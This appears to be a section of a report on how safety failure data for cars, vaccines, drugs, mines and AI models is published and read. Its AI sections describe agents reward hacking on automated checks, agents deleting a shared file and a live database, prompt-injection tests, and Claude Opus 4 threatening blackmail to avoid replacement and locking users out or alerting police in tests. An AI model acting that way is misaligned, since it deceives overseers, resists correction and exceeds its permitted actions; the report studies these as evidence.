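A raw count includes some crashes more than once. General Motors and Cruise each filed a report on every Cruise incident, and a contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers filed its own reports on crashes in supervised cars. Such duplicates are one reason 1,692 records shrank to 977 incidents. NHTSA warned in its 2022 summary that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". NHTSA also notes that companies have reported driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa.

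NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules on June 16, 2025. For automated driving, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hit its car and the only harm was damage of $1,000 or less. It must still report minor damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. It must also report more serious crashes, such as those in which someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated, whatever the cost of the damage. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information.

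These changes bring the federal record closer to police data, but they also mean that crash counts from before and after can't be compared directly. Suppose a fleet reported 100 crashes in its last year under the old rule, 60 of them minor bumps from other cars. The next year it drives twice as far, just as safely, and has 200 crashes. Under the new rule, it leaves out 120 minor bumps and reports 80 crashes. A reader who compares the two reports would see a 20% fall in crashes and a 60% fall in crashes per mile, although the number of crashes doubled and the rate stayed the same.

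The mix of crashes in the record will also change. In the older data, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 9% of crashes. Minor bumps caused by other drivers are now left out while those caused by the automated car are still counted, so that share should rise even if the cars drive exactly as before. Even the new threshold does not quite match the one for human drivers, because driverless cars carry expensive sensors on the outside. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a light knock can push the repair bill past the limit. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because a large change might make it harder to compare reports over time.

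### Spontaneous reports about medicines

The rate at which a drug harms people is the number it has harmed divided by the number who took it. Databases of spontaneous reports contain neither figure, partly because patients and doctors leave many problems unreported.

Coincidence alone can produce an alarming number of reports. Suppose a million older people receive a harmless vaccine, and 5 in every 1,000 people of that age have a stroke each year. About 96 of them will have a stroke in the week after the injection. If doctors report half of these, the database will list 48 strokes following vaccination. A reader would need to compare those 48 with the number expected without the vaccine, which the reports don't provide.

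Drug safety researchers partly get round the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. It asks whether a given problem makes up a larger part of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others. Here is an invented example for liver injury:

| | Liver injury | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 |
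| Reports about all other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a/b) ÷ (c/d), or ad/bc. Here it is (40 × 99,000) ÷ (960 × 1,000), or about 4.1. Taking the ratio's natural logarithm, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiating gives an approximate 95% interval of 3.0 to 5.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

The ratio would be the same whether the 40 reports came from 10,000 patients or 10 million, so the table does not show that drug X makes liver injury four times as likely. Publicity can also change the ratio. If a news story about drug X and the liver prompts 80 more people to report liver injuries, *a* rises to 120 and the ratio to 12.4, even though no additional patients have been hurt.

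The ratio can also make a drug look safer than it is. Suppose drug X becomes known for causing a mild rash, and 3,000 people report one. Then *b* rises from 960 to 3,960, and the ratio for liver injury falls to exactly 1, which suggests there is nothing to investigate even though there are still 40 liver injuries. A low ratio therefore does not prove a drug safe, though a high one is a good reason to look at medical records or run a study in which researchers know how many people took the drug.

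### AI test rates

An elicited failure rate at least has a denominator, the number of test runs. The trouble is that people do not use the model under test conditions all the time. The two rates are related like this:

rate in use = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂

Here *w* is the share of ordinary runs in which the test's conditions arise, r₁ is the failure rate under those conditions, and r₂ is the failure rate in all other runs. A good test measures r₁ but not *w* or r₂.

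Suppose a model fails in 5% of test runs, the test conditions come up in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the model never fails this way otherwise. It would then fail in five of every million ordinary runs (0.0001 × 0.05), a rate 10,000 times lower than in the test. But over 100 million runs it would still fail about 500 times, so a low rate in use does not make the test result unimportant.

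A raw failure count can also understate the risk when a test leaves out conditions that make failure more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, and how they come to cheat on a task to pass an automated check, known as reward hacking. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested only agents without such a neighbor would therefore report a rate of about 2%. If one agent in ten had a cheating neighbor in practice, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 44%, or 6.2%. If half of them did, it would be 23%. Because Vaid's figures come from experiments, they show how much a test can miss but don't measure how often agents cheat in real use.

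A failure count also depends on how testers detect failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to look for cheating in its test records and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since that model may miss some cases. Test settings can also raise a rate. In the simulations described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers turned off safeguards designed to block such attacks so they could see what the model would attempt without them.

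The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes rates of this kind for many models. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

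Gray Swan tested every model on the same scenarios, so the tracker provides the comparison that crash counts lack, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the leader's 0.8% or to the 8.0% of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The order of models in that range could easily change if Gray Swan ran the test again.

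None of these figures measures how often agents cheat in actual use, although Gray Swan describes the tasks as "ordinary". The average gives each scenario the same weight, so an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, whether that situation comes up at work every hour or once a year. A company deciding which model to buy would need to know how closely its own work resembles the scenarios where the model cheated.

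People can also easily lose track of the denominator when they repeat a figure. Faisal wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of "scenarios", but the figure is a percentage of runs. There were 25 scenarios, so 0.8% of them would be a fifth of one scenario.

### Collections of AI incidents

Incident reports from users, researchers and journalists are AI's closest equivalent to spontaneous reports about medicines. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts, and classes 3.4% of them as severe. The 3.4% is a share of the complaints people chose to post, and nobody knows how many other runs went without incident.

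*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A generative AI agent itself acted in 336 of these records, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm to a real person or organization. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, caution that the 24% reflects what they collected and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

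Of the 487 records in the whole registry, 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks and accidents that happened in the world, and 179 of those involved real harm. The percentage therefore depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities researchers reported. Leaving out one prolific research website raises the 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, with no change in how any agent behaved.

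Percentages from the registry can also mislead. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which have little independence, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But only 7 of the 83 assistant records describe real attacks or accidents, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. The rest are mostly laboratory demonstrations and disclosed flaws, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some of the groups are tiny, so this does not show that autonomy is harmless, but the gap between 8% and 54% is not evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

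The registry is more useful for showing what tests miss. It includes 92 failures that no attacker provoked, such as the coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Real harm followed in 87 of them. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a widely known security test in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, so a model could pass them all and still fail when no one is attacking it.

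## Whether readers misread safety data, and what they do next

A crash count without mileage can mislead a careful reader, but only surveys and experiments can show how many readers it misleads and what they do next. These studies measure three outcomes that people often confuse: false beliefs about the facts, such as thinking that a vaccine caused every death that followed it; lower trust in the company or agency behind a product; and lower use of the product. The misinterpretation argument requires false beliefs to cause lower use, so lower use alone does not prove that readers misread the data.

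### Beliefs about deaths after vaccination

The US government collects spontaneous reports about vaccines in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can file a report or read the database, so it is a good place to look for public misreading. *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) describes surveys that asked Americans whether the deaths in VAERS were confirmed to have been caused by COVID-19 vaccination. The correct answer was no.

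| Answer | January 2022 | April 2022 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (wrong) | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Not confirmed (right) | 19% | 22% | 27% |
| Not sure | 74% | 70% | 63% |

Most people did not know the answer, and correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by almost three to one. Between January and August, the share who were unsure fell by 11 points, while the share who answered correctly rose by eight and the share who answered wrongly rose by three. If growing attention to VAERS caused the change, it informed more people than it misled, though the one in ten American adults who answered wrongly still amounts to about 26 million people.

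People who wrongly thought the deaths were confirmed were also more likely to think the vaccines had killed thousands of Americans. In April 2022, 55% of them believed this, while 71% of people who knew the deaths were unconfirmed rejected it. We can't tell from the survey which belief came first, since someone who already thinks a vaccine is deadly may assume that the reports prove it.

Readers had many chances to be misled about VAERS data. In a random sample of 92 web items that mentioned VAERS between March 2020 and April 2023, Jamieson and colleagues found that only 24 described the data accurately, and half of those were fact-checks. In May 2021 Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, told viewers that 3,362 people "apparently died after getting the COVID vaccine". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with the FDA, had reviewed the records and found no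 evidence that vaccination had contributed to the deaths. By March 2023 VAERS held 19,476 reports of deaths, and the CDC had linked nine deaths to a vaccine, all to Johnson & Johnson's.

Carlson used raw failure data in his broadcast to suggest a false conclusion, even though the government had published warnings about the data. But the surveys don't show how many viewers believed him or skipped a vaccination as a result.

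People can also become more afraid of a product while reports of harm from it fall. Sonawane, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety Concerns and Adverse Event Reporting*, studied the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of US parents who refused the vaccine for their adolescents over safety concerns rose by 79.9%, while adverse event reports fell from 44.7 to 29.4 per 100,000 doses. Parents who followed the published rate would have had less reason to worry, so it is unlikely to have caused the refusals. Individual stories may have caused them, whether or not those stories came from VAERS, the US database of adverse event reports.

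### What happened when people read the reports

Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of such stories directly in *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance*. They hoped that showing people how the government tracks possible harms would make them trust vaccines more. They randomly assigned 1,259 American adults to three groups, all of which read the CDC's standard two-page leaflet on the HPV vaccine.

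One group read only the leaflet. A second also read an explanation of VAERS and the totals for 2013, when about 10 million vaccinations had led to reports of 24 people disabled and seven possible deaths. The third read all of this and the detailed report of every one of those events. The Communication Initiative gives the results in a summary that has the same title as the study.

| What the group read | Would give a 12-year-old the vaccine | Trust in the CDC |
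|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 73% | Baseline |
| Leaflet, explanation and totals | 78% | Slightly higher |
| Leaflet, explanation, totals and detailed reports | 61% | Lower |

The totals did not frighten people. They included seven deaths but also the 10 million vaccinations, so readers could see that such reports were rare. With about 420 people in each group, the apparent gain of five points on this question is small enough that it could be due to chance, although the researchers found greater acceptance overall.

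The detailed reports had a much larger effect. Acceptance was 17 points lower than in the group that saw only the totals, with an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 23 points. Readers of the detailed reports also had the denominator and an explanation of what the reports could not prove, which suggests that context does not always solve the problem.

False belief explains at most part of the drop. When the researchers asked how many of the seven deaths the vaccine had caused, the most common answer among those who had read the reports was none (40.5%). Only nine people (2.2%) blamed it for all seven. More than half blamed it for some but not all of the deaths, though the reports could not establish that it had caused any. People who had less education or already thought the vaccine risky were more likely to blame it.

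Scherer and colleagues considered several explanations. People might have interpreted the reports to suit their existing views, but then the reports should have affected vaccine sceptics differently from everyone else, and they did not. The medical jargon might have made people less certain. Or the reports might have described the harms so vividly that people avoided the vaccine even when they judged that it had not caused those harms. This last explanation best fits Scherer's comment in a press release, reported in Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016), that stories can influence acceptance "even when people don't completely believe them".

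A defender of withholding could therefore drop the claim that readers misread the data and argue instead that vivid reports put people off a useful product, whether or not they believe the reports. The experiment supports this argument better than it supports the original one. But the argument would justify only withholding the narratives or making them less prominent, not hiding the totals.

Participants in the experiment answered a question about an imaginary 12-year-old just after reading, and nobody tracked their real vaccination decisions afterward. Few members of the public would read all of a year's serious reports. They are more likely to see one or two of the worst on social media, without the totals, which could have a larger effect than the one Scherer and colleagues measured. No group saw the number of deaths without the number of vaccinations, so the experiment does not show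 how readers respond to a death count alone.

### Early warnings and open drawbacks

Stopping a treatment can be more dangerous than refusing a new product, because the patient is already ill. Under a 2007 law, the FDA posts a quarterly list of drugs for which its spontaneous reports suggest a possible safety problem. For *Transparency and the Food and Drug Administration* (2013), Löfstedt, Bouder and Chakraborty surveyed 433 physicians and 1,000 American adults online about this early posting. More than a quarter of the public said they would stop taking their medicine if they found it on the list. The physicians opposed early posting, while the public generally favored it.

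A signal means that the FDA has a possible problem to investigate, which may turn out to be a coincidence. A patient who stops a necessary drug because of a signal could well come to harm, so the finding supports the physicians' caution. It is weaker evidence that patients misread signals, because a patient might understand that the problem is unconfirmed and still prefer to switch to another drug while the FDA investigates. Löfstedt and colleagues also asked people about an imagined situation, and some of those who said they would stop might in practice phone a doctor first.

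The experiments on COVID-19 vaccines compared openness with vague reassurance, the alternative that officials might actually choose. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants received vague messages about a vaccine, and others received specific information about its good or bad features.

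Specific information about drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it left people with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Because willingness and trust can move in opposite directions, a single measure of public "confidence" can be misleading. A company that looked only at acceptance would conclude that openness had failed.

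The people who hesitated after reading about a vaccine's drawbacks had not necessarily made a mistake. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls their hesitancy "reason-based" and argues that officials can still explain to them why the vaccine may be worth having, whereas it is much harder to reason with someone who suspects a cover-up. This is Petersen's interpretation, and the study measured willingness to be vaccinated, not actual vaccinations. The reluctance could still have led to deaths during a pandemic if enough people had acted on it.

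Reassurance can also fail later, when bad news arrives. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement about vaccine effectiveness that was either certain or openly uncertain. Everyone then read conflicting information. Intention to get vaccinated fell further among people who had read the certain version, by 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56), and so did trust in government. The sample was small and the conflicting news came straight afterwards, but the result suggests that a company that hides known failures may only postpone the loss of customers, and perhaps increase it.

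The Communication Initiative also summarizes two British experiments on messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power. People who began with a negative or neutral view, whom a company would most need to win over, tended to find balanced messages more trustworthy than persuasive ones.

Readers also misunderstand good news. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that only 25.1% of the 1,744 American adults the FDA surveyed understood that FDA approval does not necessarily mean a drug will help most people who take it. This misunderstanding probably increases drug sales.

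### Judging a crash when a computer was driving

Experiments on self-driving cars have mostly measured blame rather than beliefs about how dangerous the cars are. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 British participants six traffic incidents. Each incident had three versions: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced human, and half that it was a computer with "an impeccable safety record". In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the computer more than the human and trusted it less, although the events were identical.

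The pattern reversed sharply in an incident involving a bus, where people blamed the human more. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so because they thought a human was better placed to see the accident coming. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judge each driver by what they think it ought to be good at, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found a more uniform bias. People took account of the situation's difficulty but blamed the automated car more regardless.

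Harsher blame may be unfair without being a factual error. Someone who thinks a computer should never get distracted can reasonably blame it more for missing a pedestrian. A study of 967 trial judges by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) is better evidence of a mistake, because the judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them, even though the severity of an injury doesn't depend on who was driving. Judges can act on such a bias by awarding higher damages, so the study supports the misinterpretation argument's claim that a few influential readers can do harm. It does not show that crash statistics caused the bias, or that hiding them would remove it.

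When a human and a computer share the driving, the bias can go the other way. In an experiment in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), 786 Americans read about crashes in which a pedestrian died while one driver was in control of the car and another was ready to step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Zhang and colleagues summarize this line of research as finding that people blame the human more when both made errors. Cars with driver assistance divide the driving similarly, so some readers of a crash report may be too lenient towards the carmaker.

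In the first of the three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing service would have to be before they would use it. About half answered for a self-driving car and the rest for a human driver whose safety record was available. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

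People were choosy about human drivers too, so prejudice against machines may not fully explain their reluctance. They were clearly more reluctant to ride with a computer than with an equally safe human only when the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average. At lower levels of safety, the difference was not statistically significant.

Their opinion of their own driving mattered more. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The scale did not let people rate themselves worse than average, which will have inflated the figure somewhat, but people also greatly overrated themselves in a second study without that restriction. Anyone who really did avoid two-thirds of accidents would be right to turn down a car that avoided a tenth of them. Most of these respondents were wrong about their own driving rather than about the car. Neither publishing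 a comparator nor withholding crash data would correct that error.

Opinion polls show how people reacted to real crashes. In polls by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The share rose to 73% in the AAA's next poll, of just over 1,000 adults, according to *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (The Truth About Cars, 2018).

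A change of ten points is too large to be sampling error, but it isn't clear that people had misread anything. The car's sensors had reportedly detected Herzberg, and its software had classified her as a false positive. People who became more afraid had learned something true about at least one company's cars. They may have been wrong to apply it to every company, but the poll didn't cover that. It also measured only fear, at a time when hardly anyone could take a driverless ride.

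Fatal crashes do not always have this effect. After news of a deadly Tesla crash in 2016, one survey found that awareness of self-driving technology rose about ten points in six weeks and interest in it fell only about three, according to Fortune (2016). In both years people were reacting to news of a death, which would have become public even without a rule on crash reporting.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail headlines

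In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the relevant passages at length in his blog post *System Card* (2025). In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

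In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. It made the threat more often when the emails implied that the values differed. In another passage, Anthropic wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. It added that the model generally preferred to preserve itself by ethical means and sometimes used harmful ones when no ethical means were available.

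The 84% figure is compatible with the statement that the behavior is rare. The 84% is an elicited failure rate, from a scenario that gave the model a threat, a secret and a prompt to think about its goals, all at once. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet supplies none of these. A reader who saw only the 84% would greatly overestimate the danger in ordinary use, and one who saw only "rare" would not learn how the model behaved when the conditions did arise.

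A few days later, the Fortune journalist Sharon Goldman quoted some of the headlines, which stated that the model "will scheme", had "resorted to blackmail" and had the "ability to deceive" (*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, 2025). The table compares those phrases, Goldman's article and Willison's post with what Anthropic wrote in the card.

| Detail in the system card | Headline phrases | Goldman | Willison |
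|---|---|---|---|
| The company in the test was fictional | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic told the model to consider long-term consequences | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model blackmailed in 84% of runs | No | "Frequently" | Yes |
| Extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit | No | No | Yes |
| Extreme actions were more common than in earlier models | No | No | Yes |

Some of the full headlines may have mentioned a test, but they can hardly have had room for all these details. "Will scheme" is the worst of the three phrases, since it turns behavior under special conditions into a prediction. "Resorted to blackmail" is true of the test but misleading about behavior outside it. The headlines also left out that Claude Opus 4 compared unfavorably with earlier models, which would not have reassured readers.

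Journalists easily found the blackmail passage despite the card's length, and the main conditions were in the same paragraph as the 84%. Goldman's article kept those conditions but omitted the remark about rarity, which was in a different passage. This suggests that journalists are more likely to report a qualification if it appears next to the striking result, though one article is very weak evidence.

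Anthropic's context was also incomplete. The quoted passages used the word "rare" but gave no rate, so journalists lacked one of the most useful facts, a figure for how often the model might attempt blackmail in normal work. Headline writers also dropped conditions that were available to them. Nobody put the test rate, the conditions and the expected rarity in a single sentence near the front, though Goldman's opening did part of this by specifying that the blackmail happened "during a safety test". The episode therefore does not show that contextualized disclosure fails.

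Misleading headlines don't prove that readers were misled. Goldman worried that people would start to wonder whether a chatbot was plotting against them each time they used it. That belief would be false and could plausibly lead people to use chatbots less, but the article cites no survey showing that anyone held it.

The evidence on trust is only slightly better. Goldman reports a "great deal of backlash" on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust the model and Anthropic. Much of the backlash concerned a different test result, in which the model reported wrongdoing to the authorities. People who post on social media are not a representative sample, and some were describing other people's distrust rather than their own.

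Greater caution would have been sensible for some customers. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model might lock users out of systems or email the police and the press. This happened when its users were doing something seriously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Anthropic advised customers to be careful with such instructions in ethically questionable settings. A business that stopped giving them for this reason would have understood the card correctly.

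Neither Goldman nor Willison gives figures on whether people used Claude Opus 4 less because of the coverage. The effect would be hard to measure because Anthropic published the card around the time it launched the model, so there is no earlier period of normal use to compare. Even if sales rose, they might have risen faster without the headlines, and if they fell, the cause could be price or a competitor's new model.

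None of the experiments on vaccines, medicines and cars showed anyone a system card, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The HPV vaccine experiment suggests that a vivid blackmail story could put people off a model even if they know the test was fictional. But someone who uses a chatbot every day can weigh the story against hundreds of ordinary conversations, while a parent cannot try out a vaccine before deciding. The COVID-19 experiments found that openness about drawbacks increased trust in health authorities. AI developers, however, sell the products whose failures they publish, and their candor may earn them more trust than it earns health authorities, or less.

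Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing randomly chosen groups the 84% figure alone, the figure with the test conditions, or the figure with the test conditions and a plain statement of how rarely those conditions arise. They could then ask readers how often they expect blackmail in ordinary use, how far they trust the developer, and whether they would use the model. Answers to the first question would show whether readers had misunderstood the figure. Comparing them with answers to the third would show whether the people who would avoid the model were the ones who had misunderstood.

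## Whether publishing failures slows innovation

Losing customers is only one way that publishing failures could slow a new technology. Companies also spend time compiling the reports, investors may take their money elsewhere, and rivals may use the information. But publishing also lets developers learn from one another's failures without repeating them.

Misreading could drive away customers or investors, but publishing could also add compliance costs or help rivals even if no one misread the data. So evidence that publication slows innovation supports the misinterpretation argument only if misreading causes the slowdown.

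### The cost of compiling reports

NHTSA estimates that crash reporting under the Standing General Order takes the average company about 175 hours a year, a little over a month of one employee's time. It estimates the total labor cost at $2.4 million, or about $22,000 per company. It assumes that an engineer does half the work on each report and that managers and a lawyer do the rest. The reporting would therefore take the equivalent of about five full-time engineers nationwide.

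Companies vary widely around this average. If Tesla still files more than four in five of the driver-assistance reports, it will spend about 6,500 hours a year on them, or more than three full-time jobs, at a cost of about $800,000. A start-up with a few test cars will spend far less, though it also has fewer people to spare.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the estimate is too low, mainly because NHTSA counts only the reports companies file, not the crashes they have to review. A carmaker must review every crash it hears about, including through a lawsuit, a news story or an unverified complaint, to decide whether to report it. First accounts are often ambiguous, so the company has to keep looking for new information that would make the crash reportable. Because driver assistance is spreading to more cars every year, the Alliance also disputes NHTSA's assumption that experience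 has made reporting more efficient.

The Alliance cites the roughly 18,000 crash claims and notices that manufacturers submitted each year between 2018 and 2022, under older rules, to show how much checking is involved. Not all of these involved cars with driver assistance, and the Alliance does not say how long each one takes to check. If each took an hour, checking them would nearly double the total, to about 340 hours per company. NHTSA replied that its figures are averages and that many reports are straightforward, but this doesn't account for the time companies spend on crashes they never report.

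Even the doubled figure comes to only about 30 cents for each of the 15.7 million new vehicles sold in the United States for the 2025 model year. The burden can also fall without any new secrecy. NHTSA still publishes the reports, but its latest estimate of the burden is 39% lower than the one before. Among other changes, companies with no crashes no longer have to file a monthly report.

### Robotaxis and lost demand

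In the surveys and experiments on demand, people mostly said what they would do, but the growth of self-driving services offers some evidence of how people actually behave. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles between July 2021 and December 2024, while the company had to report its crashes and NHTSA published them.

NHTSA's forecasts suggest that automated driving has kept growing. Companies filed 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles in those three and a half years. The agency now expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year, even though it no longer requires reports of many minor bumps. The most likely reason is more driving, but a crash count cannot establish this, and the forecast includes test vehicles as well as robotaxis. According to the Alliance, the share of new vehicles with driver assistance also nearly doubled between the 2021 and 2025 model years.

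This growth rules out the most extreme prediction, that no self-driving service could expand while the government published its crashes. It does not show that publication was harmless, because the order applies to the whole country and leaves no similar group of American companies that kept their crashes secret to compare. Without the order, services might have grown faster, or more slowly if published records reassured city officials or passengers.

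Other things changed at the same time, including the technology, its cost and the number of places that allowed it. Comparing states with different reporting rules would not solve the problem, because companies also choose where to operate based on weather, permits and customers. Lost demand also does not always slow a service, because a company with more ride requests than cars can lose some nervous passengers and still fill every car.

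### Investors and rejection letters

A small drug company may depend on a single product, so investors' reaction to a rejection can decide whether it survives. Many of the 200 or more complete response letters that the FDA released in July 2025 were already public elsewhere. The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it promised to publish new letters promptly. The same day, it posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) noted that some of the 89 were less than six months old and concerned drugs still in development.

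The firm's main objection was legal. The FDA's regulations bar it from disclosing that an application exists before it sends an approval letter. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had argued that companies own their data but "don't own the thinking of the FDA reviewers", as quoted in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*. His argument does not explain how publication complies with the regulations, though it may be a good reason to change them.

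In its fiscal year 2027 budget request, the FDA asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose certain information from the letters. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (2026) lists this among 27 proposals. The disclosures would cover "deficiencies in safety and efficacy data", according to BioSpace, and the FDA says they could help other developers avoid the same deficiencies. A new law would remove much of the legal objection to disclosure, although the request doesn't prove that the FDA lacks the power already. The law might not resolve the objection for manufacturing problems, which Arnold & Porter found in nearly all of the 89 letters.

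An unnamed drug company also argued that badly redacted letters could lead people to misinterpret the FDA's conclusions. In a petition on April 20, 2026, it asked the agency for advance notice of publication and a chance to propose redactions, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), another law firm's briefing. Arnold & Porter similarly warned that published inspection findings could cause "misperceptions" about a company or its contract manufacturer if readers lacked the context.

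This worry is reasonable, but the context is often missing because the FDA redacted it. The agency tends to redact manufacturing details heavily to protect trade secrets, so an investor may learn that a factory failed an inspection without learning whether the fault was trivial. More redaction would make that problem worse. A company that thinks its problem looks worse than it is can publish the details itself, or explain which deficiencies the FDA found and how it plans to fix them, as Debevoise suggests.

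Some investor objections do not involve misreading. Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, told BioSpace that small companies "want to be able to control messaging with investors" and will find this hard once the letters are public. Shareholders may also use the letters in lawsuits alleging that a company misled them. Lawsuits are expensive even when they fail, but a company that described its rejection accurately has less to fear from them. The trade group PhRMA, which had earlier opposed the release of patient-level trial data, told BioSpace that it supported more transparency if the agency redacted the letters properly.

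The two law firms and BioSpace predict effects on investors but do not measure them. A fall in a company's share price after a published rejection would not show that publication caused it, because the shares would probably fall after an unpublished rejection too. Researchers would have to isolate the extra fall caused by publishing the letter, then determine whether investors had misread it or learned something true, since companies' own announcements often left out much of what the FDA had told them.

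Publication can also help a company raise money. Suppose half of all rejected drugs have a fixable manufacturing fault and are worth $100 million each, while the other half do not work and are worth nothing. Investors who can't tell them apart will value each at $50 million. Once they can read the letters, they will pay up to $100 million for a drug with a fixable fault and stop funding companies whose drugs don't work, which is no loss to innovation.

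### Safety records at US mines

Mining gave researchers a rare chance to measure what happens when investors pay more attention to safety failures. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law on financial regulation, required publicly traded mine owners to include their injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. The government already published this information on a website, so the law only made it more prominent. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the requirement with mines whose owners were not.

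*Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the researchers worked, reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. The law also required a separate filing whenever a mine received an "imminent danger order", which is issued for a particularly serious breach. When companies made this filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government's website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company had filed it with the financial regulator.

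So publication did cost these companies something, partly through investors. But the investors were reacting to real safety breaches, and the companies responded by making their mines safer. Some of the fall in injuries could reflect mine operators reporting fewer of them, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount.

The study measured productivity in mines, which is different from innovation, and it provides no direct evidence on whether companies would develop fewer new products. Its figures do show that counting only the lost productivity would be misleading. For a group of mines with 1,000 injuries a year, the change would prevent about 130 injuries and reduce productivity by less than 1%.

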